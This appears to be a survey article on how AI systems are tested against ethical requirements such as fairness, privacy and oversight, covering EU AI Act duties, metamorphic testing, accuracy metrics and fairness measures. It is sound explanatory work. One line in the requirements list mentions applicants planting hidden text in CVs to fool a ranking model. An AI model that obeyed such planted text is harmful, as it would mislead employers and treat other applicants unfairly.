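# Testing AI systems against ethical requirements: methods, coverage and readiness for regulation

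## What it means to test an AI system against an ethical requirement

Testing an AI system against an ethical requirement means observing the system to find out whether it meets a demand such as fairness, privacy, transparency or human control. These demands first circulated as guidelines and company principles. The European Union has since turned many of them into law, so companies that sell AI for sensitive purposes must show that their systems comply, and authorities must be able to check. Most of the methods come from software testing. Some come from social science, where researchers have long measured discrimination by sending employers matched pairs of fictitious job applications.

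An ethical requirement is a demand on a system that comes from an ethical principle or a right. An AI-based system is a product or service with at least one AI component, and it includes ordinary software, data and users. For example, an employer might upload a job advertisement and two hundred CVs to a system that ranks applicants, and a recruiter then reads the top twenty. A language model compares each CV with the advertisement, but the system also includes a program that extracts text from the files, a database, and the screen that shows the recruiter the list. Wotawa (2021), in *On the Use of Available Testing Methods for Verification & Validation*, argues that testers have to examine all such parts and their interactions, since good performance by the AI component may not be enough. If the text extractor drops the second page of some CVs, those applicants may be ranked too low even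 if the model is fair.

### Test cases, oracles and controls

A test case is a single planned trial of a system. *The software testing technical terms*, a glossary from the German testing company imbus, lists its parts as preconditions, inputs, any actions, and expected results. For the ranking system, the preconditions could be a particular version of the software and an advertisement for a payroll accountant. The input could be two CVs, identical except that one lacks a certificate the advertisement requires. The expected result would be that the CV with the certificate comes first. The tester runs the system and compares its ranking with the expected result.

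A test oracle is the means of judging whether an output is right or wrong. Here it is the simple rule that, of two otherwise equal applicants, the one with the required certificate is better. "Treat applicants fairly" gives a tester no such rule, so someone first has to choose a criterion, an observable condition that shows whether the requirement is met in this context. One possible criterion is that an applicant's first name does not affect the ranking. A metric measures this, for example as the average number of places an applicant moves when the name changes. A threshold is the metric value required for a pass.

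Engineers also separate verification from validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, validation whether it serves its purpose for the people who use it or live with its decisions. Suppose the specification of the ranking system has one sentence on fairness: first names must not change the order. Testers swap names on thousands of CVs, the order holds, and verification succeeds. Validation can still fail. The system might push down everyone with a two-year gap in employment, which would hit parents who stayed at home with small children, and nothing in the specification forbids it. With ethical requirements much of the trouble sits here, because any specification is one contestable reading of the principle behind it. (Machine-learning developers also use "validation" for tuning a model on a separate set of data. That is a different activity.)

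A test measures how a system behaves, while a control checks that a process, document or safeguard exists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to sort the checks that European law might require, and applies both kinds to the data, the model, the organisation's processes and the final product. For example, feeding the ranking system pairs of CVs is a test of the final product, and checking whether the employer keeps tamper-evident logs of each ranking is a control on its processes.

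Controls and tests provide different evidence. All seven checks that Buscemi and colleagues list under human agency and oversight are controls, including one that a human operator can take over from the system at any time. A recruiter may have an override button but never press it, and finding that out would require a test with recruiters at work. In practice, the distinction between controls and tests is not always clear. Buscemi and colleagues count stress testing as a test, but the assessor has to find out whether someone has exposed the system to extreme loads, and could do that by reading a report.

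### Why AI-based systems are harder to test

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines machine learning testing as any activity designed to reveal machine-learning bugs. It defines a bug as any imperfection that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions. That definition would also work for ordinary software, but with machine learning it is harder to specify the required conditions and to observe the existing ones.

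In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A conventional program for ranking job applicants might give five points for a degree and two for each year of experience, and a tester who doubts a result can read the code that produced it. A machine-learning system gets its rules from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit a set of examples. If the examples are an employer's past hiring decisions, the system can learn any patterns in them, including discriminatory ones that nobody would openly write into a program.

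The *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies professional testers, says that requirements for AI systems often begin as vague goals that the training data then fill in. Testers may therefore be unable to trace a requirement to the part of the system that implements it. Zhang and colleagues observe that low accuracy typically arises from the data, the learning program and the underlying software framework in combination, so testing components separately does not help much and testers have to focus more on the whole system.

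For many inputs, nobody knows the right output, which is called the oracle problem. The payroll certificate was an easy case, but experienced recruiters would disagree about which of two hundred real applicants should come thirty-seventh. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that past hiring decisions cannot settle the question, because human recruiters also make invalid and biased choices. The problem is partly inherent in the technology, since people build these systems to answer questions that nobody has answered yet. As partial remedies, testers can ask experts, accept any output within an agreed range, or compare the system with a second one built by an independent team. But experts can be wrong, and two systems that contain the same open-source components may agree because they share a defect.

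Outputs can also differ between two runs on the same input. Language models commonly choose each word partly at random, and even a model with fixed settings can vary slightly because of rounding and the way parallel hardware does calculations. A single pass or failure therefore proves little, so testers run many cases and treat the results as a sample. ISTQB gives an example for safety-critical systems, in which a tester who wants to claim 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence needs 299 cases, and the system must pass them all. If the true pass rate were only 99 per cent, the chance of 299 passes in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5 per cent. This calculation assumes that the cases are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use. That is a strong assumption for job applications, since the next vacancy may attract quite different people.

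Test results also go out of date. Some systems keep learning after release. Many others are locked, meaning that their behaviour changes only when developers retrain or replace the model. ISTQB treats an updated locked system as a new system that needs a new round of tests, which becomes expensive when updates are frequent. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for a staffing company, argue in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that hand-made pairs of CVs cannot keep up with how often companies retrain their matching systems. They have language models write the CVs instead.

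Even if nobody changes a system, the conditions it operates in can become different from those it was tested in. In data drift, the inputs change, for instance when applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots. In concept drift, the right answer changes while the input stays the same, for instance when a once optional licence becomes a legal requirement for the job.

### Metamorphic relations

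When no oracle is available, testers usually check how two outputs relate to each other. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced this idea for ordinary programs. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, it is hard to confirm that the answer, say 34 kilometres, is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. So the tester swaps the two points and runs the program again. If it now returns 31 kilometres, the tester knows that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the correct one.

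A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a system's outputs should relate when a tester changes an input in a known way. Wotawa suggests that some moral rules fit this form, such as the rule that a chatbot's answer should stay the same when the user's race or sex changes. For systems that rank applicants, Castleman and colleagues work from two conditions. R(c) denotes the set of candidate c's job-relevant qualifications.

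- If R(c) contains everything in R(d) and something more, the system must prefer c to d.
- If R(c) and R(d) are the same, the system must treat c and d as equally qualified, whatever their names, race, sex or unrelated hobbies.

To turn these into test cases, Castleman and colleagues extract the required and preferred qualifications from a real job advertisement and have a language model generate a CV that meets exactly the required ones. They remove a few of those at random to create a weaker candidate, or add a few preferred ones to create a stronger one. For the second condition, they copy the CV, reword it, and give each version a signal of race and sex, such as a name or an award from a professional association for one demographic group. Given such a pair, a system should decline to choose if it can, and otherwise should pick each group about half the time over many pairs.

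Neither condition applies to most real comparisons. If one applicant has the better degree and the other has more experience, neither set of qualifications contains the other, so the tester has no expected result. Castleman and colleagues therefore describe their conditions as necessary in an idealised setting. A bad system may satisfy some of them. For example, a system that sorted CVs by time of arrival would keep the same order when the tester changed the names, but it would be useless to the employer and would fail the first condition.

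The relation itself can also be wrong, and ISTQB warns that passing a test based on a wrong relation creates false confidence. For example, the rule that more experience must raise a candidate's rank is wrong when the vacancy is for a trainee.

### Which requirements, and where the law comes in

The usual list of ethical requirements comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) list seven requirements. The examples after each one show how it could apply to the ranking system.

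- Human agency and oversight: a recruiter can question the ranking and overrule it.
- Technical robustness and safety: an unusual layout, or hidden text that an applicant has planted to fool the model, does not upset the order.
- Privacy and data governance: the system uses only data that the employer may lawfully use, and one applicant's details do not leak to another.
- Transparency: applicants know that software ranks them and can get an explanation.
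- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: sex, ethnic origin or disability does not cost anyone a place.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the employer has considered what automated ranking does to people's access to work, and how much energy it uses.
- Accountability: a named person answers for errors, and an applicant can complain to somebody.

The guidelines are not binding, but the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the EU AI Act, turned much of their content into law. It sets four levels of risk. It bans some uses of AI, imposes strict requirements on high-risk uses, requires openness towards users in a third group, and leaves the rest largely alone. It also has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk example, so the strict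 requirements apply to the ranking system. These requirements, in Articles 9 to 15, cover risk management (9), data governance, including the detection of bias (10), technical documentation (11), record-keeping (12), information for the organisations that use the system (13), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). Article 9 also requires testing, and the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must define the metrics and thresholds beforehand. The Act does not set the thresholds itself. It leaves such technical detail to harmonised standards, which the Commission requests, a recognised European standards organisation (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) drafts, and the EU's Official Journal then cites. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities take the system to meet the legal requirements unless they can show otherwise.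 The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. Under Article 40, the presumption applies only as far as the standard covers the requirement in question. For now it helps few providers, because the standards are late and legislators have postponed the high-risk rules.

The guidelines and the Act match only loosely. None of the seven articles is titled "Fairness", and none deals specifically with environmental well-being. Buscemi and colleagues group the Act's duties under the guidelines' seven requirements and find that they need four more headings: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. These four concern what an organisation does and records, so they suit controls more than tests.

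### Systematic and comprehensive

Testing is systematic if the test cases come from a repeatable procedure, so that a second team starting from the same requirement would arrive at much the same cases. Castleman and colleagues' method of deriving pairs of CVs from a job advertisement is systematic in this sense. A tester who types in whatever CVs come to mind may find serious faults, but nobody else can reconstruct why the tester chose those CVs and no others. General procedures for testing AI, such as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), do not define what counts as fair in recruitment.

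Testing can be comprehensive only relative to a stated list of what it must cover, and coverage is the share of that list that the tests have exercised. For ordinary programs, the list can be the code itself, and testers measure how much of it their tests have run. This works less well for a neural network, whose behaviour depends more on learned numbers than on lines of code, and Wotawa notes that the versions of coverage adapted to neural networks may mislead. For ethical requirements, somebody has to draw up the list, and it has to name things like groups of people, situations of use and kinds of harm.

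Two lists of characteristics to test can differ a good deal, even for the same sort of system. Yashwant and colleagues vary sex or gender, age, place of residence, language and signs of disability. Castleman and colleagues vary race and sex, with two values for each. Neither list includes religion, so an employer could run both sets of tests and still not know how the system treats an applicant whose CV mentions a mosque.

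## From an ethical principle to a testable requirement

An ethical principle such as privacy applies to every AI-based system, so it is too general to serve as a test of any one of them. Someone must first specify what the principle requires of a particular system in its setting, then choose a criterion, a metric and a threshold. The table shows these steps for privacy in the system that ranks job applicants. The entries are illustrative, and another team could defend different ones in every row after the first.

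| Step | Example | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Privacy | Legislators, expert panels, company boards |
| Requirement | The system keeps a rejected applicant's CV for six months at most | The provider, with its lawyers and customers |
| Criterion | After six months, nobody can retrieve the applicant's details | Developers and testers |
| Metric | Number of expired CVs, out of 500, from which a tester recovers a name or address | Testers |
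| Threshold | Zero | The provider, whom an authority may later challenge |

### What the principle means here

Most ethical principles have more than one reasonable meaning. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, gives three for privacy and applies them to a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a time. If privacy is control, users decide who gets which data, so the app needs a record of their decisions and a screen for changing them. If privacy is contextual integrity, information should flow only in ways that suit the setting in which people gave it. For example, patients tell their doctor things they would not tell their employer. The designers have to work out the norms for each setting in advance and build them into the app.

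The six-month rule in the table comes from the secrecy reading. It doesn't help an applicant who wants to know which employers have seen her CV. A tester who receives only the last three rows would not know that someone had chosen between readings.

IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital farming, describes these steps as translation rather than deduction. Nobody can derive "six months" from "respect privacy", but people can give reasons for it and check the chain in reverse. Van de Poel suggests taking a design requirement and asking what purpose it serves. If nobody can answer, the requirement may no longer be connected to any principle.

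A requirement must also specify where in the system it applies. Nitta, Ohashi and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Impact Assessment based on Requirement Engineering*, attach each requirement to an interaction between parts of the system, or between the system and a person. Their model has four layers. The upper two come from the European ethics guidelines and the accompanying checklist, and the lower two from use cases and past incidents. In their example, software screens loan applications and a loan officer makes the final decision. Gender bias can pass from the training data to the model and from the model to its output. The officer can also rely too heavily on that output, and the applicant needs a way to object. Fairness in lending therefore becomes requirements on four interactions, two of which involve people.

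### Down to the numbers

Several schemes for the lower steps build on the VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators, observables) from the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020). *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) summarises how the model treats transparency. One criterion is that the provider discloses where its data came from, an indicator is whether anyone has documented the data, and an observable is a comprehensible log of all training and operating data. In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) add principles below the values to specify how to act, since a value describes only a desirable state. They applied this version to a robot that scouts radiological hazards and to a face-swapping program, and argue that each context needs its own adaptation.

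The VCIO model produces a label that grades a system on each value, which the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, contrasts with a simple yes/no seal. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) criticizes the label for requiring no minimum score. A buyer or regulator still has to decide which grade is good enough, which may be reasonable, since a toy and a hospital system hardly need the same grade.

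*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes et al., 2026) turns five ethical principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable) into numerical tests for a military drone that searches an area and reports assets such as a mobile radar. It breaks the principles into 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables. For one observable, the drone passes if it detects a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which the vehicle is in view, counting only detections with a confidence above 0.35. Neither threshold follows from the five principles. The "ethical difficulty" of this check depends on rain, fog, altitude and time of day, so the check measures whether the drone can detect a vehicle in difficult conditions. Detection matters because a drone that misses or misidentifies vehicles is dangerous, but a perfect score would not show whether anyone should be searching for them.

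### Who decides, and who has a say

In the lower rows of the table, the people who decide are mostly engineers. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) describes how, in cybersecurity, engineers and risk analysts decide whose interests a risk model represents and which trade-offs are acceptable. Their decisions stay "frozen" in the model, where the professionals who use it do not see them.

Design methods try to involve other people earlier. Van de Poel distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology, from indirect ones, who are only affected by it. Recruiters are direct stakeholders of the ranking system, while many applicants are indirect ones because they send a CV to an employer without using the software. Stakeholders' stated wishes cannot settle the matter alone, because some people value things that are wrong, such as discrimination. Van de Poel proposes joint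 deliberation rather than leaving the decision to the designers. In such deliberation, people may agree on a requirement while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Negotiation is riskier, because the most powerful parties can settle on something that is morally unacceptable to people who did not take part.

Consultation can take place when principles are interpreted or when a system is designed and tested. *Ethics as a service* (2021) describes a framework for start-ups from Digital Catapult, a British innovation agency, which interpreted its principles with the help of AI practitioners and people affected by AI. Consultation can also be narrower in practice than intended. Buscemi and colleagues include a check that affected users and communities take part in design and testing. When they apply it to software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by the Swedish company Scania, the participants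 are security experts and engineers, with no drivers among them.

Once the parties agree on a requirement, they can write it into an acceptance test, which a system must pass before the customer accepts it. *RAI Acceptance Testing*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, applies this practice to ethical requirements ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). The team writes each requirement as a user story, a short statement of what somebody needs from the system, and attaches a test to it. For the ranking system, a story might be that an applicant who took a year off for cancer treatment does not want the gap to count against her. The test could use 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in such a gap. The customer can write the test before the developers write the code, and the team records who dealt with each problem and how. CSIRO concedes that such tests need frequent updates and may not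 cover every ethical concern. It also describes them as a contract between customer and developers, which does not include the applicant as a party.

*Test-Driven Ethics for Machine Learning*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, instead proposes that developers write several tests for each principle, expect mixed results and discuss them with stakeholders, including marginalised groups. It treats each version of the system as a hypothesis about its ethical effects. The article acknowledges that this takes a good deal of time and coordination, but the discussion can reveal that a test was wrong, whereas a test treated as a contract shows only whether the system passed. The two approaches are compatible if the provider revises its tests between versions and fixes the thresholds before each new round. The EU AI Act requires metrics and thresholds to be set in advance, so a provider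 could not decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

### From the law to a list of checks

Buscemi and colleagues work from the legal duties in the Act. They break their eleven high-level requirements into 48 sub-requirements and attach 66 methods. Under fairness, for example, the sub-requirement "fairness in algorithms" has one method, which is to verify that somebody has applied fairness metrics across protected groups. The table counts the controls and tests under each requirement:

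| Requirement | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 8 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 4 | 1 |
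| Record keeping | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **53** | **13** |

Four in five methods in the mapping are controls. The Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but an assessor who followed the mapping would check only whether the means of oversight exist. Oversight can be measured. Researchers already record how often users accept a system's suggestions and how far its advice shifts their own judgement, so the missing tests are a gap in the mapping.

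These checks are also spread unevenly across their targets. Forty-five of the 66 methods concern processes at least in part, and only nine concern the model. By contrast, *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of adherence to ethical principles from 257 computing papers, nearly all published before September 2023, and 57 per cent of those measures assess the model. If Buscemi and colleagues read the Act correctly, most of the available measures assess the target with the fewest legal checks. They do not present their reading as definitive, and other ways of breaking down the Act would give other counts.

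The mapping also doesn't specify metrics or thresholds. It requires fairness metrics but leaves the choice of metric to whoever applies it. In the Scania case, the check for bias in the data meant balancing the examples of different attacks. This makes sense for an intrusion detector but has little to do with discrimination against people.

### Four choices behind one number

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines the remaining steps for one phrase in Article 15 of the Act, which requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Accuracy here means how well a system does its task in general, which is broader than the statistic called accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. To judge whether a system meets this requirement, a provider has to select metrics, balance them, measure them on representative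 data and set thresholds. The paper's running example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles.

Suppose that 2 in 1,000 people have melanoma. A system that always answers "no" is 99.8 per cent accurate because it is right about the other 998, but it misses both people who have the disease. The table compares this system with two invented ones, each tested on 100,000 people, of whom 200 have melanoma.

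| | Always "no" | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 | 180 | 120 |
| False alarms | 0 | 4,990 | 998 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% | 98.9% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are right) | undefined | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92.5% | 79.5% |

The useless system has the best accuracy. System A misses 20 melanomas and B misses 80, but A raises 3,992 more false alarms. To choose between them, someone must decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma. The break-even point is 3,992 divided by 60, or about 67. Anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is worse than 67 needless referrals should choose A. Accuracy counts the two errors equally, which hardly anyone would defend for cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that any such ratio is controversial, because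 it assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

Combining metrics into one score raises the same problem. F1 combines precision and recall, while balanced accuracy averages the share of sick people and the share of healthy people whom the system classifies correctly. B has the higher F1 and A the higher balanced accuracy, so a provider could make either system rank first by choosing the formula. Combined scores can also hide failures. In Diller and colleagues' scheme, the score for a group of checks is the lowest difficulty among those the drone passed. In their worked example, the drone passes checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, so it scores 30. In the next run it fails the easiest check, which drops out of the calculation, and its score rises to 50. A separate confidence figure falls to two thirds, but a reader who looks only at the score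 would think the drone had improved. Reporting each metric separately avoids this, although the provider then needs a threshold for each one.

The test data can change the result as much as the formula does. If testers collect 500 pictures of melanomas and 500 of harmless moles, system A finds 450 melanomas and raises 25 false alarms, so its precision is 95 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent in the general population. Results for small groups are also uncertain. If 10 of the 200 melanoma patients have dark skin and A finds nine of them, its recall in that group is also 90 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 55 to almost 100 per cent. Developers can sample so that sex, age and ethnicity each have the right share, but combinations such as older black women may still be too rare for a reliable measurement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues regard the choice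 of which characteristics to balance as a moral one, because it determines which groups the measurement is reliable for.

The threshold depends on what the software is used for. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should do better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level may be enough. A provider that compares the software with doctors still has to choose between the average doctor and the best one. It also has to decide how to account for uncertainty. With a threshold of 88 per cent recall, system A passes on its measured 90 per cent, but the plausible range runs from about 85 to 94, so it would fail a stricter rule that required the whole range to meet the threshold.

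Many developers never set a threshold for acceptable performance. Rismani and colleagues found an explicit criterion for only 27 per cent of their 791 measures, and little discussion of thresholds even for those. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) analysed compliance questionnaires for nine AI systems, at least three of which had metrics without a proper acceptance threshold. "Better than baseline" did not count as a threshold, because a system can beat a poor baseline and still perform poorly. A European standard on accuracy is in preparation, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to prescribe procedures and let providers choose the threshold values. Standard-setters tend to avoid hard moral questions, and experts have not agreed on acceptable error rates.

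### Values that resist numbers

Dignity and autonomy fit this scheme badly. A chatbot that humiliates one user in a thousand would score a nearly perfect 99.9 per cent on a metric of respectful answers. A percentage also makes it easy to trade slightly less dignity for much faster service, and many people invoke dignity precisely to rule out such trades. Autonomy is hard to measure. Researchers often use questionnaires that ask users how much control they felt, but a skilfully manipulated user may report feeling entirely in control.

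People apply a criterion whether or not they state it. A hospital that buys system B without discussion has still acted as if a missed melanoma were no worse than 67 false alarms. The provider of the chatbot has accepted some rate of humiliation by releasing it. If the criterion is written down as a number, patients and regulators can at least dispute it.

This reply is a convincing argument for stating criteria, but a criterion need not be a score. "A person reads every CV before the employer rejects it" is definite, an assessor can check it, and it doesn't allow gains elsewhere to offset a violation. The objection therefore still holds against averages and combined scores, and for dignity a plain prohibition is often better.

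In Rismani and colleagues' collection, about 90 per cent of the measures concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The rest cover seven other principles, including dignity, autonomy, solidarity, responsibility and sustainability. Fashion or convenience may explain some of this imbalance, since sustainability has few measures even though energy use is easy to measure. But all the measures for dignity, autonomy and solidarity deal with how people interact with a system's outputs, and many of the instruments in that area are questionnaires. Even for the popular principles, the measures tend to assess something far removed from the harm itself. The review found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component to harm that users experienced.

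Where measurement fails, developers and assessors mostly rely on design rules and controls. For autonomy, IoF2020 proposes that a system always show users their options, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. An assessor can check that the system displays these options, but not whether doing so makes people freer. For accountability, assessors usually check for named responsibilities, logs and a complaints channel. Buscemi and colleagues' table has only one line for fundamental rights as a whole, "Assess whether system design aligns with fundamental rights", which restates the requirement without giving a way to test it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes combining statistical measures of fairness with procedural controls and remedies, so that a good score could not replace a person's right to object.

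Researchers can also watch how people and institutions use a system, an ethnographic approach that Communications of the ACM recommends. A researcher who spent two weeks in an employer's recruitment office might learn that rejected applicants never receive a reply, which measuring the ranking would not reveal.

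## Testing for discrimination

Testers have a great many measures for discrimination, but few for dignity. Choosing among the discrimination measures is difficult because a system can pass one and fail another. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a requirement that loan software treat applicants fairly whatever their financial background. "Fairly" could refer to approval rates or to mistakes, and "financial background" might include income, past jobs or home address, any of which can act as a proxy for ethnic origin.

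### Four measures

Suppose the system that ranks job applicants instead invites or rejects each one. G is an applicant's group, D = 1 means the system invites the applicant, and Y = 1 means the applicant is suitable for the job. P(D=1 | G=a) is the share of applicants in group a whom the system invites.

- Demographic parity means equal invitation rates: P(D=1 | G=a) = P(D=1 | G=b).
- Equalised odds means equal invitation rates among suitable people and also among unsuitable ones: P(D=1 | Y=y, G=a) = P(D=1 | Y=y, G=b), for y = 1 and y = 0.
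- Predictive parity means that an invitation is equally reliable in both groups: P(Y=1 | D=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 | D=1, G=b).
- Causal discrimination is the share of inputs for which changing only the protected attribute changes the output. If K is the set of possible inputs and S(k) the decision on input k, it is the share of all k in K for which some k′ exists that differs from k only in that attribute and S(k′) ≠ S(k).

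The measures need different data. A tester needs the decisions and each person's group to check demographic parity. Equalised odds and predictive parity also require Y, the actual outcome. Employers never learn how the people they rejected would have done the job, so a tester cannot check equalised odds from hiring records alone. Testing for causal discrimination requires no data on real people, because the tester can invent an applicant, run the system twice with only the applicant's group changed, and compare the results.

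Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, introduced the causal measure because comparisons between groups can miss discrimination. They imagine a bank whose software lends to a random 30 per cent of purple applicants and to the 30 per cent of green applicants with the most savings. Demographic parity holds exactly, yet a purple applicant with large savings can be refused a loan that an otherwise identical green applicant would get. Software that favours green people in some cases and purple people in others can also show no difference on average.

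### Why a system cannot satisfy them all

In a hypothetical example, a hiring system screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are suitable for the job. In both groups, the system invites 80 per cent of the suitable applicants (its sensitivity, or recall), and 80 per cent of those it invites are suitable (its precision).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
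| Suitable | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and invited | 400 | 160 |
| Invited in total | 500 | 200 |
| Unsuitable but invited | 100 | 40 |
| Unsuitable in total | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Predictive parity holds, but equalised odds does not, because an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an invitation as one from group B. Demographic parity also fails, because the invitation rate is 50 per cent for group A and 20 per cent for group B.

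Adjusting the system cannot remove the conflict. If p is the share of suitable people in a group (the base rate), then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity.

With equal precision and sensitivity, only p / (1 − p) differs between the groups. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the false positive rates must differ by a factor of four. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related theorem in 2016 for systems that give each person a risk score. They considered two conditions. A given score should correspond to the same risk in every group, and people with the same actual outcome should get the same average score whatever their group. Both conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

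The theorems explain a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. As Ramadan and colleagues recount, ProPublica journalists showed in 2016 that its error rates differed between black and white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was equally accurate for both groups and satisfied predictive parity. Both sets of figures could be correct because the two groups' recorded rates of reoffending differed.

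Someone therefore has to decide which equality to give up. In the hiring example, a designer could fix the sensitivity at 80 per cent and the false positive rate at 5 per cent in both groups, but precision would then be 94 per cent in group A and 80 per cent in group B. The designer could instead keep precision at 80 per cent and the false positive rate at 5 per cent in both groups, but the system may then find only 20 per cent of the suitable people in group A, against 80 per cent in group B. If the system invites 350 people from each group to achieve demographic parity, at least 150 of those from group B will be unsuitable.

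One common way to choose between fairness measures is to consider who each error harms. A defendant wrongly labelled dangerous may lose their liberty, which is a reason to equalise false positive rates across groups in court. An unsuitable applicant who gets an interview loses a few hours, so in recruitment it matters more that suitable applicants have the same chance of an interview in every group.

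Another reply is that Y itself may be biased. If "suitable" means that past managers gave someone good ratings, the base rates may reflect the managers' prejudice, and anyone using a measure that relies on Y accepts those ratings as correct. Ramadan and colleagues cite American hospital software that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need. It rated black patients as less ill than equally sick white patients, yet error rates calculated against cost could still have looked equal. Where Y is doubtful, demographic parity is the safer check, because it doesn't use Y. American regulators have a rule of thumb for it in employment: a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. Group B's is two fifths. New York City's bias audit law also relies on such ratios. A low ratio does not prove discrimination, but the employer then has to explain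 it.

Better prediction also makes the conflict smaller. With precision and sensitivity of 95 per cent, the two false positive rates would be 5 and 1.25 per cent, a difference that many people might tolerate. Few requirements need exact equality, so a provider can set a limit on each difference and accept a larger one where it does less harm.

### How Themis works

Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, a tool that measures causal discrimination automatically. The user supplies the program, its input characteristics with their permitted values, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. Each characteristic must have a limited set of values, so the user sorts ages, for example, into bands.

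1. It draws an input at random from the permitted values and runs the program on it.
2. It changes only the protected characteristics and runs the program again, trying other values until the output changes or no values remain.
3. If the output changed, it counts the input as a case of discrimination.
4. After a minimum number of inputs, it calculates the share p of such cases among the r inputs so far, and the margin of error z × √(p(1 − p)/r), where z depends on the confidence level. It stops if the margin is below the user's limit, and otherwise draws another input.

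At 99 per cent confidence and a margin of five percentage points, z is 2.58 and about 660 random inputs are enough even in the worst case. If p is 11 per cent, about 260 are enough. The minimum in step 4 is necessary because the formula gives a margin of zero until a case turns up. Themis also stores every result so it can reuse a run when it tests another characteristic.

Users may not know which characteristics a program might discriminate on. Thirteen characteristics can be combined in 8,191 ways, and Themis can search for every combination whose discrimination score exceeds a chosen threshold. It starts with single characteristics and skips larger sets that contain one already over the threshold, because those sets must exceed it too. If changing sex flips the decision for 20 per cent of inputs, then changing sex or race must flip it for at least 20 per cent. In the evaluation, this pruning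 cut the number of tests for causal discrimination by a factor of 148 on average, with a range from 1.2 to 735. Pruning saves the most tests on programs that discriminate heavily.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight programs that predicted people's income from American census records or their creditworthiness from German credit data. Twelve of the versions used methods that researchers had designed to prevent discrimination. One of these, a decision tree meant to ignore sex, gave men and women positive decisions at rates only 0.5 percentage points apart, but changing sex alone flipped its decision for 11.3 per cent of inputs. Changing race alone flipped the decision for 38.4 per cent, though the program was not designed to prevent discrimination by race. Versions with no protection mostly discriminated less than the protected ones.

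These figures describe random inputs, not real people. The census data record both sex and family relation, so changing only the sex of a married man creates a female husband, and the program's treatment of such a case may have no practical importance. Themis can also run on realistic cases that the user provides, but the evaluation did not try this. Small differences between scores are also unreliable. One program scored 8.9 per cent for sex on the group measure and 7.2 per cent on the causal one, but an exact group score can never exceed the causal score, so sampling error must account for the difference.

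### Metamorphic tests of language models

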